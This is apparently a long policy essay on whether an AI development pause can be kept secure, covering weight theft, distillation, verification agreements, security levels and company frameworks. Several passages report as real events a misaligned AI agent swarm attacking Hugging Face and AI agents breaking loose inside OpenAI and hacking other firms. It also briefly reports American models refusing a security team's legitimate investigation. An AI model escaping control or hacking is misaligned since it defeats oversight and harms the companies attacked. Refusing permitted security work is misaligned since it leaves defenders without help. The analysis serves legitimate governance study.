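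It is uncertain how much Chinese developers now rely on American models. In its paper *2028*, Anthropic says they follow so closely because of distillation and evasion of export controls. If Anthropic is right about distillation, a slowdown would leave them with less to copy. But they would keep the chips they have obtained, which stay useful however slowly American models improve. The same evidence also supports blocking distillation and export-control evasion while continuing to build, which AI companies would find more attractive.

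How much of its lead the US loses by slowing down depends on whether those leaks continue. Suppose Chinese developers can keep pace with American ones while they have new models and methods to copy, but would advance at half that speed by themselves. If the US halts for a month while its companies are still leaking, it loses half a month of its lead. If the companies have already stopped the leaks, continuing for a month would add half a month to the lead, so halting leaves the US a full month worse off than continuing. A slowdown therefore sacrifices the least lead while security is poor. That favours slowing down early over the security-first plan of saving the lead for later, but half a month is still a real loss, and an early slowdown is "basically free" only if nearly all of the rival's progress comes from leaks.

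AI Futures Project replies that the US could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The US would then have to know how far Chinese developers had got, which is difficult if they keep their best models to themselves. It might also have to speed up before its companies were secure, and China could then steal the new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

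The objection is weaker against METR's argument, which doesn't depend on who leads. A criminal group with no research programme can't build a frontier model while American companies pause, and it can do less harm with a stolen model if the models in those companies' data centres are less capable. A government that already has a comparable model gains less from stealing one, and a pause won't stop it from building a stronger one.

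Even by the project's figures, the US can gain only about a year if it slows down without other countries. Lifland believes making the risks very small would take many years, and concludes this probably requires an agreement with China.

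## The case for relying on agreement and verification

Even perfect security can't make a nine-month lead last longer than nine months, because by then the rival's own researchers will have caught up. A rival working at half its usual pace, however, needs 18 months to close the gap, and one working at a tenth needs seven and a half years. Supporters of an agreement therefore care most about getting other developers to slow down and checking that they have. They still want to protect secrets, but think it matters more to know what the other side is training.

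### What the companies proposed in 2026

Anthropic made this case in a June post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm. They argued that AI might soon design its own successors, and that developers and governments needed a way to slow down together. According to the news site Quartz, Anthropic did not call for any company to pause alone, because that would only change who was in front. A credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would also need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

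Clark and Favaro admitted that this would be hard, writing that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever secretly carried on "could inherit the lead". Anthropic's own record shows why promises are not enough. It had already walked back an internal pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, citing a political climate that favoured competitiveness over caution.

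Quartz's account of the June proposal mentions no security standard for weights. Anthropic addressed that subject the same month in a separate policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It calls for frontier developers to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test their defences regularly and describe their security programme publicly in broad terms. Developers would also give a government agency the details on request and report distillation attacks to it.

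The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those asking Washington for slowdown tools wanted only the option of a pause. The signatories set no requirement for protecting weights, but they listed "develop security measures" among the things that extra time would allow. They therefore saw security as work to do during a slowdown, whereas the security-first camp wants most of it done beforehand.

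Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents, as badly misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet. He wanted developers to slow down without halting training, and thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

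1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

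Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei considers it the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, backed his call the same day. Their support for the essay commits their companies to much less than letting evaluators in would.

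In this plan, security serves mainly to preserve the American lead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China. To keep that lead, he wanted the US to stop selling China AI chips and chipmaking equipment, crack down on distillation, and "strengthen security at the AI companies". The plan's first two steps therefore leave the slowdown as exposed to theft as the security-first camp fears, and only the third could make it last longer than the lead.

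Karpf (2026) objected to the plan in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect because governments can punish the banks, whereas Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them. Shultz welcomed the evaluators but thought Amodei's hostility towards China would damage relations with the country whose cooperation the US most needs. Both objections matter for theft, because an evaluator who finds weights badly protected can report the problem but can't compel a company to fix it, and a hostile China has more reason to steal the weights.

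In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law to slow it instead. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. The proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself, and pace the frontier. It covers security more fully than the earlier proposals did. According to the passages Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess security risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The embedded evaluators would judge whether a company's risk controls were adequate and worked as the company described.

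The limit on self-improvement would work like the AI Futures Project's nine-month wait before a new model can assist AI research, but would last perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A thief who copied the model on its first day would not have to wait, and could use it for research up to three months before the company that built it. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, which limits a thief's head start to two weeks.

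The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get". They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on capability does not itself protect model weights, but developers could include weight security among the safeguards.

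### What a thief could do under an agreement

The most detailed proposals for an international agreement come from outside the companies. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the plan, the US and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

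The plan limits training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use. The coalition would ban runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

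Suppose a company in a member country steals the world's best model. It can't openly use a large data centre to train a better one, because inspectors would see the training run. If it instead uses 16 H100s outside the monitored facilities, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, it needs a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

Even running the stolen model would be difficult with only 16 H100 chips. Each typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 1.3 terabytes, so the thief would have to compress a two-terabyte model to fit a single copy. Under verified limits, the thief could match the robbed company's best model but would struggle to get much further without being caught, whereas in an open race it could use thousands of copies for AI research and overtake the company.

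The danger comes from a party that hides a larger number of chips. Theft saves it the training run it would otherwise have needed. If the stolen model took *C* operations to train and the hidden chips perform *r* operations a second, then

time saved = *C* / *r*

The table assumes that the stolen model took 10^26 operations to train and that each chip performs 10^15 operations per second. The last column shows how long the same chips would need to train a successor that takes ten times as many operations.

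| Hidden chips | Training time saved by theft | Time to train the successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 3.8 months | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 3.8 months |

How much a cheat gains by stealing a model depends on how many chips it can hide from inspectors. If inspectors would notice more than 1,000 hidden chips, theft saves the cheat years, but it then has little hope of building the next model. If inspectors could miss 100,000, theft saves only days, but the agreement was barely restraining the cheat in the first place. These figures exclude the work a stolen model could do without further training. A cheat could also improve the stolen model with much less training than a new one needs.

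For this reason, Scher and colleagues want the agreement in place before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, limits on training are not enough, and inspectors must also control who runs it and for what. The proposal focuses on training because controls on running models would be more intrusive. An agreement signed early therefore reduces the harm that theft could cause much more than one signed after automated researchers exist.

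A member could also leave openly. The proposal keeps existing chips in use so that people can keep benefiting from today's AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that a country could then break out quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. If the data centres stayed intact, a country that had secretly stolen the best model could start developing from it on the day it left, and the others would have less time to respond with sanctions or stronger measures.

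Countries outside the agreement are another risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused without enforcing the limits on everyone else, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Stealing a model could shorten that time considerably, and a thief would target the member with the weakest security.

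### Verification gives more people access

Verification requires letting inspectors see what a developer does, which conflicts with keeping that information to as few people as possible. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information through verification as a drawback of their proposed agreement, but accept it because they think a race towards superintelligence would be worse. How much leaks depends on what the inspectors need to find out.

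Governments verifying a pause first need to know where the chips are. They can learn much of this from sales records, power use and intelligence work, without seeing models or code. This information would be more useful for sabotaging a data center than for stealing a model.

Inspectors then have to establish whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuing physical access to the chips at first. The same machines may hold a company's weights, and some inspectors would work for a rival government, since the agreement supports independent checks by the US and China. A company might therefore have to admit Chinese inspectors to data centres it has spent years protecting from Chinese intelligence. It could escort the inspectors and search their equipment, and the size of the weight files would also make them hard to remove.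 Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips would reduce the number of visits, but the coalition would have to develop it first.

Inspecting the training itself exposes more information. For runs between the two limits, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. To recognise a new method, they would have to read and understand the code, and they could then remember it. The coalition would also interview researchers, of whom probably only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the frontier. Guards could stop an inspector from leaving with a disk, but they could do little about what the inspector had learned.

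Limits on computing power make such leaks more serious, because a cheat with few chips gains the most from using them efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations four years from now could achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. A single discovery can also bring a large gain. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

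Embedded evaluators would see more than chip inspectors, because Amodei wants them to examine training pipelines as well as finished models. They are less likely than chip inspectors to work for a foreign government, but each one gives spies another insider to recruit and hackers another laptop to break into. If the same organisation supplied evaluators to several companies, a single breach could expose all of those companies.

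Sharing measurements of a model reveals much less than sharing the model itself. Nobody can rebuild a model from a perplexity score, though rivals can tell from a series of scores how fast a company is improving and roughly how far behind they are. But a company could report a false score or choose a flattering test, so somebody would still need access to the model to check the results. Agreements that restrict this access protect secrets better, but they tend to require more trust in what companies report.

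Research on verification could ease this conflict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that work done now could reduce the costs of verifying future agreements and the security concerns they raise. For example, the monitoring chips that Scher and colleagues hope for could report that they were not being used for training, without revealing the model they were running.

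### Banning research or publishing it

Scher and colleagues would ban most of the research that advances frontier AI. If governments enforced the ban, inspectors would have fewer new insights to leak, though everything researchers already knew would stay valuable. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July as a recommendation, all AI research instead becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

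*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes nearly complete openness, in which everyone can see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and can run any experiment a researcher can run. Governments can then spot dangerous research, discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Openness also removes most of the reason to steal algorithmic insights, and inspectors no longer have to keep those insights secret.

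A company could let outsiders run experiments on its servers without giving them the model's weights. AI Futures Project discusses security under the plan in a separate supplement. But if anyone can see how a company trained its model, stealing the weights mainly saves a thief the cost of the computing power needed to train it. That makes control of chips the main safeguard. In the plan, governments deliberately enter what AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's computing power.

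Published research can't be made secret again if the agreement fails. If China withdrew, an American company that had published its methods would have permanently lost whatever part of its lead came from keeping them secret. Countries and criminals outside the agreement could also read the research. Plan A therefore fits a world in which governments already control nearly all large collections of chips. Until then, publishing everything would mean that anyone cheating on the agreement needed only the hardware.

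Scher and colleagues' ban is easier to reverse, but inspectors would have to catch secret research, which might involve a few people and modest computing power. Lifland names both plans as examples of the deal the US should seek. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and the US would then need its secrets again.

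### Whether China would accept second place

Amodei wants to slow down American companies, coordinate with China and keep export controls in place while preserving the American lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The paper therefore argues that the US should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and to give up the threat in return for a mutual slowdown.

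Suppose China is six months behind when a deal takes effect. If both countries stop where they are, China stays behind for as long as the deal lasts. If both continue at half their usual pace, China still has six months' worth of progress to make up, which now takes a year. But if both agree on a ceiling and the US stops there first, China can catch up through its own work.

These versions give China very different reasons to steal. If the deal freezes the gap, theft is one of the few ways left for China to close it, and that motive would last for years. Under a common ceiling, theft saves China only the time it would otherwise need to reach the ceiling. A plan that protects a lead therefore needs strong security for as long as it lasts, while a plan that lets China catch up can rely more on inspection.

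By this standard, even the IASEAI proposal could leave a gap. Scher and colleagues say it gives up the American lead, but a ban on large training runs would leave each country with the models it already had. A Chinese developer that started behind could not train an equal model without breaking the agreement, so it would have to obtain an American one. The US could remove the motive to do so by giving Chinese companies supervised access to its models, but those models' developers would then have to give up another secret.

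Washington may reject Plan A because it lets Chinese companies catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to American algorithms and time to reach the frontier are the concessions most likely to attract China and repel the US. If a deal preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment. In its paper *2028*, Anthropic insists that democracies must lead in AI, so it is hard to see what the company would have the US offer China.

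Aschenbrenner's plan to secure the lead first and then offer China a deal has the same weakness, unless the offer includes a way to catch up. Security could still help bring about an agreement. A threat to hold China back is less convincing if Chinese agencies can steal whatever American companies build, and China has less reason to negotiate if it can count on theft. The US would have to protect its lead well enough to use it in bargaining, and then be willing to give up some of it.

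Some preparation is the same whatever the two countries decide. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. It also wants Washington to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Doing both now would allow the guidelines to cover foreign inspectors from the start.

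## The case that no pause can be secured

Guidelines for protecting weights assume that a developer can keep out a determined thief, and inspection plans assume that someone can catch a cheat in time. Many people doubt one or both assumptions. Some of them want the US to race ahead and others want governments to ban the most dangerous AI everywhere, but they often use the same arguments. The two doubts are separate, since someone can believe that weights are impossible to protect and still trust inspectors, or the reverse.

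### No defence lasts against a leading state

A commenter who had worked in formal security put this view most bluntly in the 2024 forum discussion of *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*. The proposed standard was an 80 to 90% chance of resisting a top-priority Chinese effort for two years. The commenter replied, "You're not going to get 80 percent two-year protection against that, period", and added that no measures would achieve it "short of just not creating the target".

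Part of this disagreement was a misunderstanding. The sceptic had taken "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities, as important as its own survival and more important than taking Taiwan. The commenter who proposed the standard meant one of China's three most important cyberattacks of the year, which is roughly what SL5 is meant to withstand. The sceptic apologised but still didn't think two years was realistic.

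The sceptic's technical reason was that RAND had left out many standard espionage techniques, so a company could adopt every measure on its list and still have its model stolen. The comment doesn't name the techniques, which makes the claim hard to check. The institutional reason was that no company would accept the isolation and supplier controls that RAND describes. The sceptic had often told people what the protection they wanted would require, heard that they wouldn't do it, and watched them install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. RAND's wording looked to the sceptic like the start of that process, because RAND asks for "strict limitation" of external connections to a network that is supposed to be completely isolated.

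The sceptic concluded that preparing for the aftermath of a theft would be better than counting on secrecy. People who want AI stopped can instead take the remark about "not creating the target" literally. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, gives another reason to expect defences to fail. According to the post, Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" in its model Mythos by March 2026. If such models spread, many more attackers could mount operations that only states can manage now. Defenders can use them too, and in April Anthropic started Project Glasswing to head off a cybersecurity crisis.

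Even if the sceptic is right about two years, a pause only needs protection that lasts longer than the safety work, which may take less than two years. If *q* is the chance that the weights stay secure for 24 months and the risk is constant, the chance that they stay secure for *t* months is *q*^(*t*/24). The assumptions in the first column below range from the proposed standard to something close to the sceptic's view.

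| Chance of surviving two years | Three months | Six months | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 50% | 92% | 84% | 77% |
| 20% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 69% | 47% | 33% |

A developer with only a 20% chance of avoiding theft for two years would still have a better than even chance of completing a nine-month pause. The odds could be worse if attackers are already inside when the pause begins, or better if they need months to prepare. Over ten years, however, even the proposed standard leaves only a 33% chance of avoiding theft, and a 50% chance over two years falls to 3%. The argument is therefore strong against a long slowdown that depends on secrecy, but much weaker against a short pause.

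An experiment could test the sceptic's claim more directly. If specialists were given a large budget and a year or two, and repeatedly failed to extract the weights from a system that researchers were using normally, the claim would look too strong. A lack of known thefts would prove little, because a competent thief tries not to be noticed.

### Security would arrive too late

Others accept that companies could build strong enough defences, but expect dangerous models to come first. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, says that Anthropic's whole security team in 2022 was two part-time staff. The talk still describes the problem as tractable, even with an estimate of five years to reach SL5.

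*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that even after the technical work on an SL5 system is finished, adopting it takes a long time because people have to change how they work. A company that builds its own software tools for the system also needs engineers to write them, and each new engineer could deliberately plant a vulnerability. Having engineers review one another's code reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

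According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. At that pace, a five-year security programme could end several generations of models too late.

But slowing AI development would give labs more time to secure themselves, which is why Harjas wants a slowdown. AI could also speed up the security work. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches SL5 by December 2027 largely because AI does much of the labour. AI seems more likely to speed up finding flaws in code than retraining staff or replacing suppliers.

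This objection is a reason to start improving security early. A pause beginning now would have weak protection at first, but that doesn't make a pause impossible to secure. A company could refute the objection by reaching SL5 before its models can automate AI research, or weaken it by reaching SL4 in time for a short pause.

### Rivals can catch up without stealing

In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", estimated that the United States led China by only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose that lead, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Some evidence that the lead is short came the following month, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 about five weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then briefly the world's most capable model. Independent evaluators ranked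 Kimi third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems, according to Cain (2026) in *China has subverted the AI race*.

If Chinese developers are that close, perfect security would give an American company no more time than the length of its lead. People who want to race conclude that the US must not stop. *Contain and Verify* starts from a similar premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. Even if the US builds very powerful AI first, China or anyone else could still build it later, so the post favours a treaty in which both countries limit their development and check each other. It also favours spreading defensive measures that would make it harder for a powerful AI to impose itself on the world. A commenter thought that such a commitment would ultimately have to bind everyone on Earth, and called it coherent but an uphill struggle because current trends all run against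 it.

How close rivals are depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI has put the average lag of models with public weights at around three months on its capabilities index, while an earlier analysis based on training compute gave roughly 15 months. A high score also doesn't measure how much of a model's ability its developer could have produced without American help. Stopping distillation and export-control evasion, as Anthropic wants, would test this. Sacks's worry would be well founded if Chinese developers kept pace after losing access to American model outputs and chips, but if they fell further behind, the short lead would be partly a result of American policy.

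For now, the argument implies a limit on how long one country can pause alone. A nine-month lead could cover the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner has in mind, but not the extra year or two that Amodei wants, let alone the decades that Scher and colleagues are prepared for. Supporters of pausing complain that people often treat the difficulty of a ten-year pause as a reason to reject a one-year pause too. A few extra months can be worth having even if a longer pause can't be guaranteed, especially if researchers already know how they would use the time.

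### A ban would push the work out of sight

Some advocates of nationalising AI development argue that if a pause only limits large training runs, companies will try to split them into small ones or find methods that need far less computing power. They also worry that talented staff will have less reason to stay at the biggest companies and may take their knowledge to small ones with worse security. They want the government to take over the leading projects, cut off outside access to the models and continue development cautiously, though they admit that a national project could also leak.

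Restrictions on American models have already pushed some security work to a Chinese one. Cain describes how the leading American models refused requests from Hugging Face's security team when it tried to reconstruct the July break-in, so the team downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. But switching to an existing model is much easier than moving frontier research to a place with few chips.

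Whether small groups would become dangerous depends heavily on how a pause affects research into efficiency. Suppose a hidden group has one hundredth of the computing power it would need to train today's best model. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of progress at which the power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the group could match the model in about 4.2 years. If a pause drew enough people into efficiency research to double the rate of progress, the group would need only 2.1 years. If researchers scattered and lost access to large experiments, and progress halved, it would need 8.4 years.

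Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Observers could gather evidence during the next long pause by tracking where researchers went and what they worked on. Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs and most of the relevant research. The research ban partly answers the objection but gives inspectors much more to look for.

Another response is to control hardware. Some people who want AI development stopped think governments can't contain code or ideas, but could halt production of new chips for AI data centres. A cutting-edge chip factory is very hard to hide because it costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company. But a production halt would leave existing chips in place, and a thief could use them to run a stolen model. It would also deprive medicine and other sciences of chips, which its own supporters estimate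 would cost trillions of dollars.

Governments might also continue AI development in secret. A classified programme could guard its weights better than a company does, so it wouldn't necessarily make theft easier. The greater danger is that outside safety researchers would have only older public models to study, and these would be less and less like the secret ones.

This is therefore a good objection to a rule that covers only the largest companies or training runs. It is weaker against controls that also cover chips, smaller developers and governments' own projects, though those controls would be harder to negotiate.

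### Cheats would be caught too late

Opponents of a deal with China often predict that China would comply at first and start cheating two, four or ten years later. Even if the US found out quickly, they argue, it might already have lost most of its lead because China had spent the pause building chip factories. They conclude that the US should keep developing AI, and some would refuse even to open talks. Others distrust both governments. If each secretly wants to continue, their negotiators may agree to inspections that neither side expects to work.

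The chip factory example is more about what an agreement covers than how quickly inspectors catch cheats. If the agreement doesn't mention factories, China can build them openly. Limiting factories would close that gap but make the agreement more expensive for everybody.

For secret training, inspectors don't have to catch a cheat immediately. Suppose that they take *D* months to discover a hidden project, that governments take another *R* months to stop it, and that the cheat needs *B* months to build a dangerous model. The agreement holds if

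*D* + *R* < *B*

In the earlier table of hidden chips, 10,000 chips took a little over three years to train a successor, and 100,000 chips took less than four months. If inspectors needed a year to find a project and governments needed another six months to act, they would stop the smaller project about 20 months before it finished but would be more than a year too late for the larger one. *B* would shrink each year as training methods improved, and stolen weights would also shorten it by letting the cheat skip part of the work.

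The claim that nobody can detect cheating in time is too general. It is persuasive if a country could hide 100,000 chips, but much less so if inspectors would notice 10,000. Governments could learn more about how many chips can be hidden by running exercises in which one team tries to hide a working data centre and another tries to find it.

John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, doubts that a slowdown would hold even if no one cheated in secret. In TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its name with the employees' statement, he argued that the US and China both have enormous incentives to keep moving, and that restrictions on single companies or countries would be hard to sustain until both governments and the main developers held talks. He compared this to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals eventually discussed limits because the danger had become serious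 enough.

### The objections from Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, neither government sounded ready for that conversation. ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump worried about giving up America's edge over China and thought winning would help address the risks of AI. On 26 September, shortly after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared the warnings about AI to climate change, which he has called a hoax. He also rejected working with China on the technology, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

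Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, wrote that Trump and his allies considered the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving, and that Congress was divided. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the White House "lonely" in insisting that American AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments, and thought that even Xi's position differed.

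Sacks also objected that AI companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. That is a fair point about a company acting alone, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic showed, but competitors may need the government's help to agree legally on a joint slowdown. His June warning also applies to voluntary slowdowns, since a lead of six to nine months runs out just as fast when companies choose to stop.

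Chinese officials and state media objected that Amodei's plan was aimed at China. His September essay asked Washington for export controls, action on distillation, and a crackdown on chip smuggling and on China's remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

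The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), it argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Ten days later, *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Chinese experts believed the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop both aimed to contain China.

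These charges matter most for the international part of Amodei's plan. He himself wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but by Salib and Goldstein's argument, China won't cooperate with a plan that keeps it in second place. The charges don't show that American companies can't slow down by themselves, or that inspection wouldn't work if both governments wanted it.

Political positions can also change faster than security can. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also cautioned in its headline against counting them out. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to jacquesthibs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. "Guardrails"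 could mean almost anything, and neither Trump's nor Bessent's remark commits anyone to slower training or inspections.

### Whether the same doubts support racing

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". This is a better answer to Sacks's warning about overregulation than to worries about a long halt, which would delay the US far more than most safety rules would.

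Poor security also makes racing less worthwhile. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that the winner won't stay ahead for long if the loser can easily steal its weights. The post concludes that protecting weights better could encourage countries to race, though it presents this as one possible effect and doesn't argue against security. By the earlier calculation, a theft rate of 30% a month reduces a nine-month lead to about three usable months on average, which leaves little time to work on safety or to benefit from winning.

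People who think theft is unstoppable can't easily argue that the US should race to keep a lead. People who think security will come too late have a similar problem, because racing brings the dangerous models even sooner. But someone who doubts inspection can consistently prefer to keep building, because those doubts are a reason not to trust an agreement.

The best remaining case for racing is that a rival with a strong research programme of its own could overtake the US during a pause. Stealing everything the US has would only bring a rival level.

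## Rules that tie AI development to security levels

A developer can promise not to develop models with a certain dangerous ability until it can protect them to a certain standard. This promise delays development only if the developer's security falls behind.

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies, none of them Chinese, had published safety policies of this general kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that eleven covered the security of model weights, but only eight gave conditions for halting development.

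### When a dangerous model arrives before the security

A company writing such a rule has to choose which capability triggers the rule, what security the company will then need, and what it will stop doing if that security isn't ready. The last choice matters most for a slowdown, because a company that only delays a release can keep training.

A halt to development goes further, but it usually starts when a test shows that a model already has the capability. The company then begins its pause with its best model behind defences it has just judged too weak. If the chance of theft were 10% a month and better defences took four months to build, there would be a 34% chance that someone would steal the model before they were ready.

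A company can avoid this by acting before it reaches the threshold. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the dangerous capability, measured in computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, gives an example in which this adjusted computing power grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would give nearly ten months' warning. If AI doubled the pace of progress, adjusted computing power would grow 81-fold in a year and the warning would shrink to about five months.

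Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it couldn't reliably predict how much more scaling a model needed to reach a threshold. Without a buffer, a company may have to start improving its security when it already needs the improvements.

### What the leading companies promise

The table compares the rules for AI that can do AI research, because a stolen copy of such a model would help a rival most. The OpenAI entries come from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the Google DeepMind entries describe the *Frontier Safety Framework* as it stood in 2025.

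| Company | Capability that triggers the rule | Security called for | Attackers left out | When the company may relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or that plausibly causes a doubling in the pace of AI progress | About SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry | Top-priority state operations, which are beyond SL4; rivals bound by a credible safety regime | It makes no unconditional promise, and delays only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safety measures |
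| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": AI as useful as a good mid-career engineer for every researcher. "Critical": fully automated AI research | A list of controls for High; a standard to be specified later for Critical, with a halt until then | None named | If a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but must say so and stay more protective than the rival |
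| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI research with people largely out of the loop | About SL4, or SL3 for slightly weaker systems | Top-priority state operations | It calls its levels recommendations, and may not adopt them unless other developers do |

No company in the table promises SL5. Anthropic wants developers to show that even users backed by leading states couldn't do catastrophic harm with stolen weights, and expects this to require about SL4. But on RAND's scale, SL4 protects only against a state's standard operations, and a state might well give top priority to stealing an automated AI researcher.

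OpenAI's position is harder to judge because OpenAI lists its High controls without saying which attackers the controls should stop. One outside critic thought the list looked like SL2 or slightly better.

Anthropic's exemption for rivals under a safety regime makes sense if everyone complies with the regime. But in a joint slowdown, a member that secretly cheats is among those with the most to gain from theft, and the exemption would let the other members weaken their security against it.

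The thresholds also differ in how early they would stop development. OpenAI would count AI's ability as critical if it delivered a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. In three months at that pace, the company would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and a thief could take all of it. OpenAI would also count a superhuman AI researcher as critical, which might trigger the halt sooner.

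### How Anthropic gave up its promise to halt

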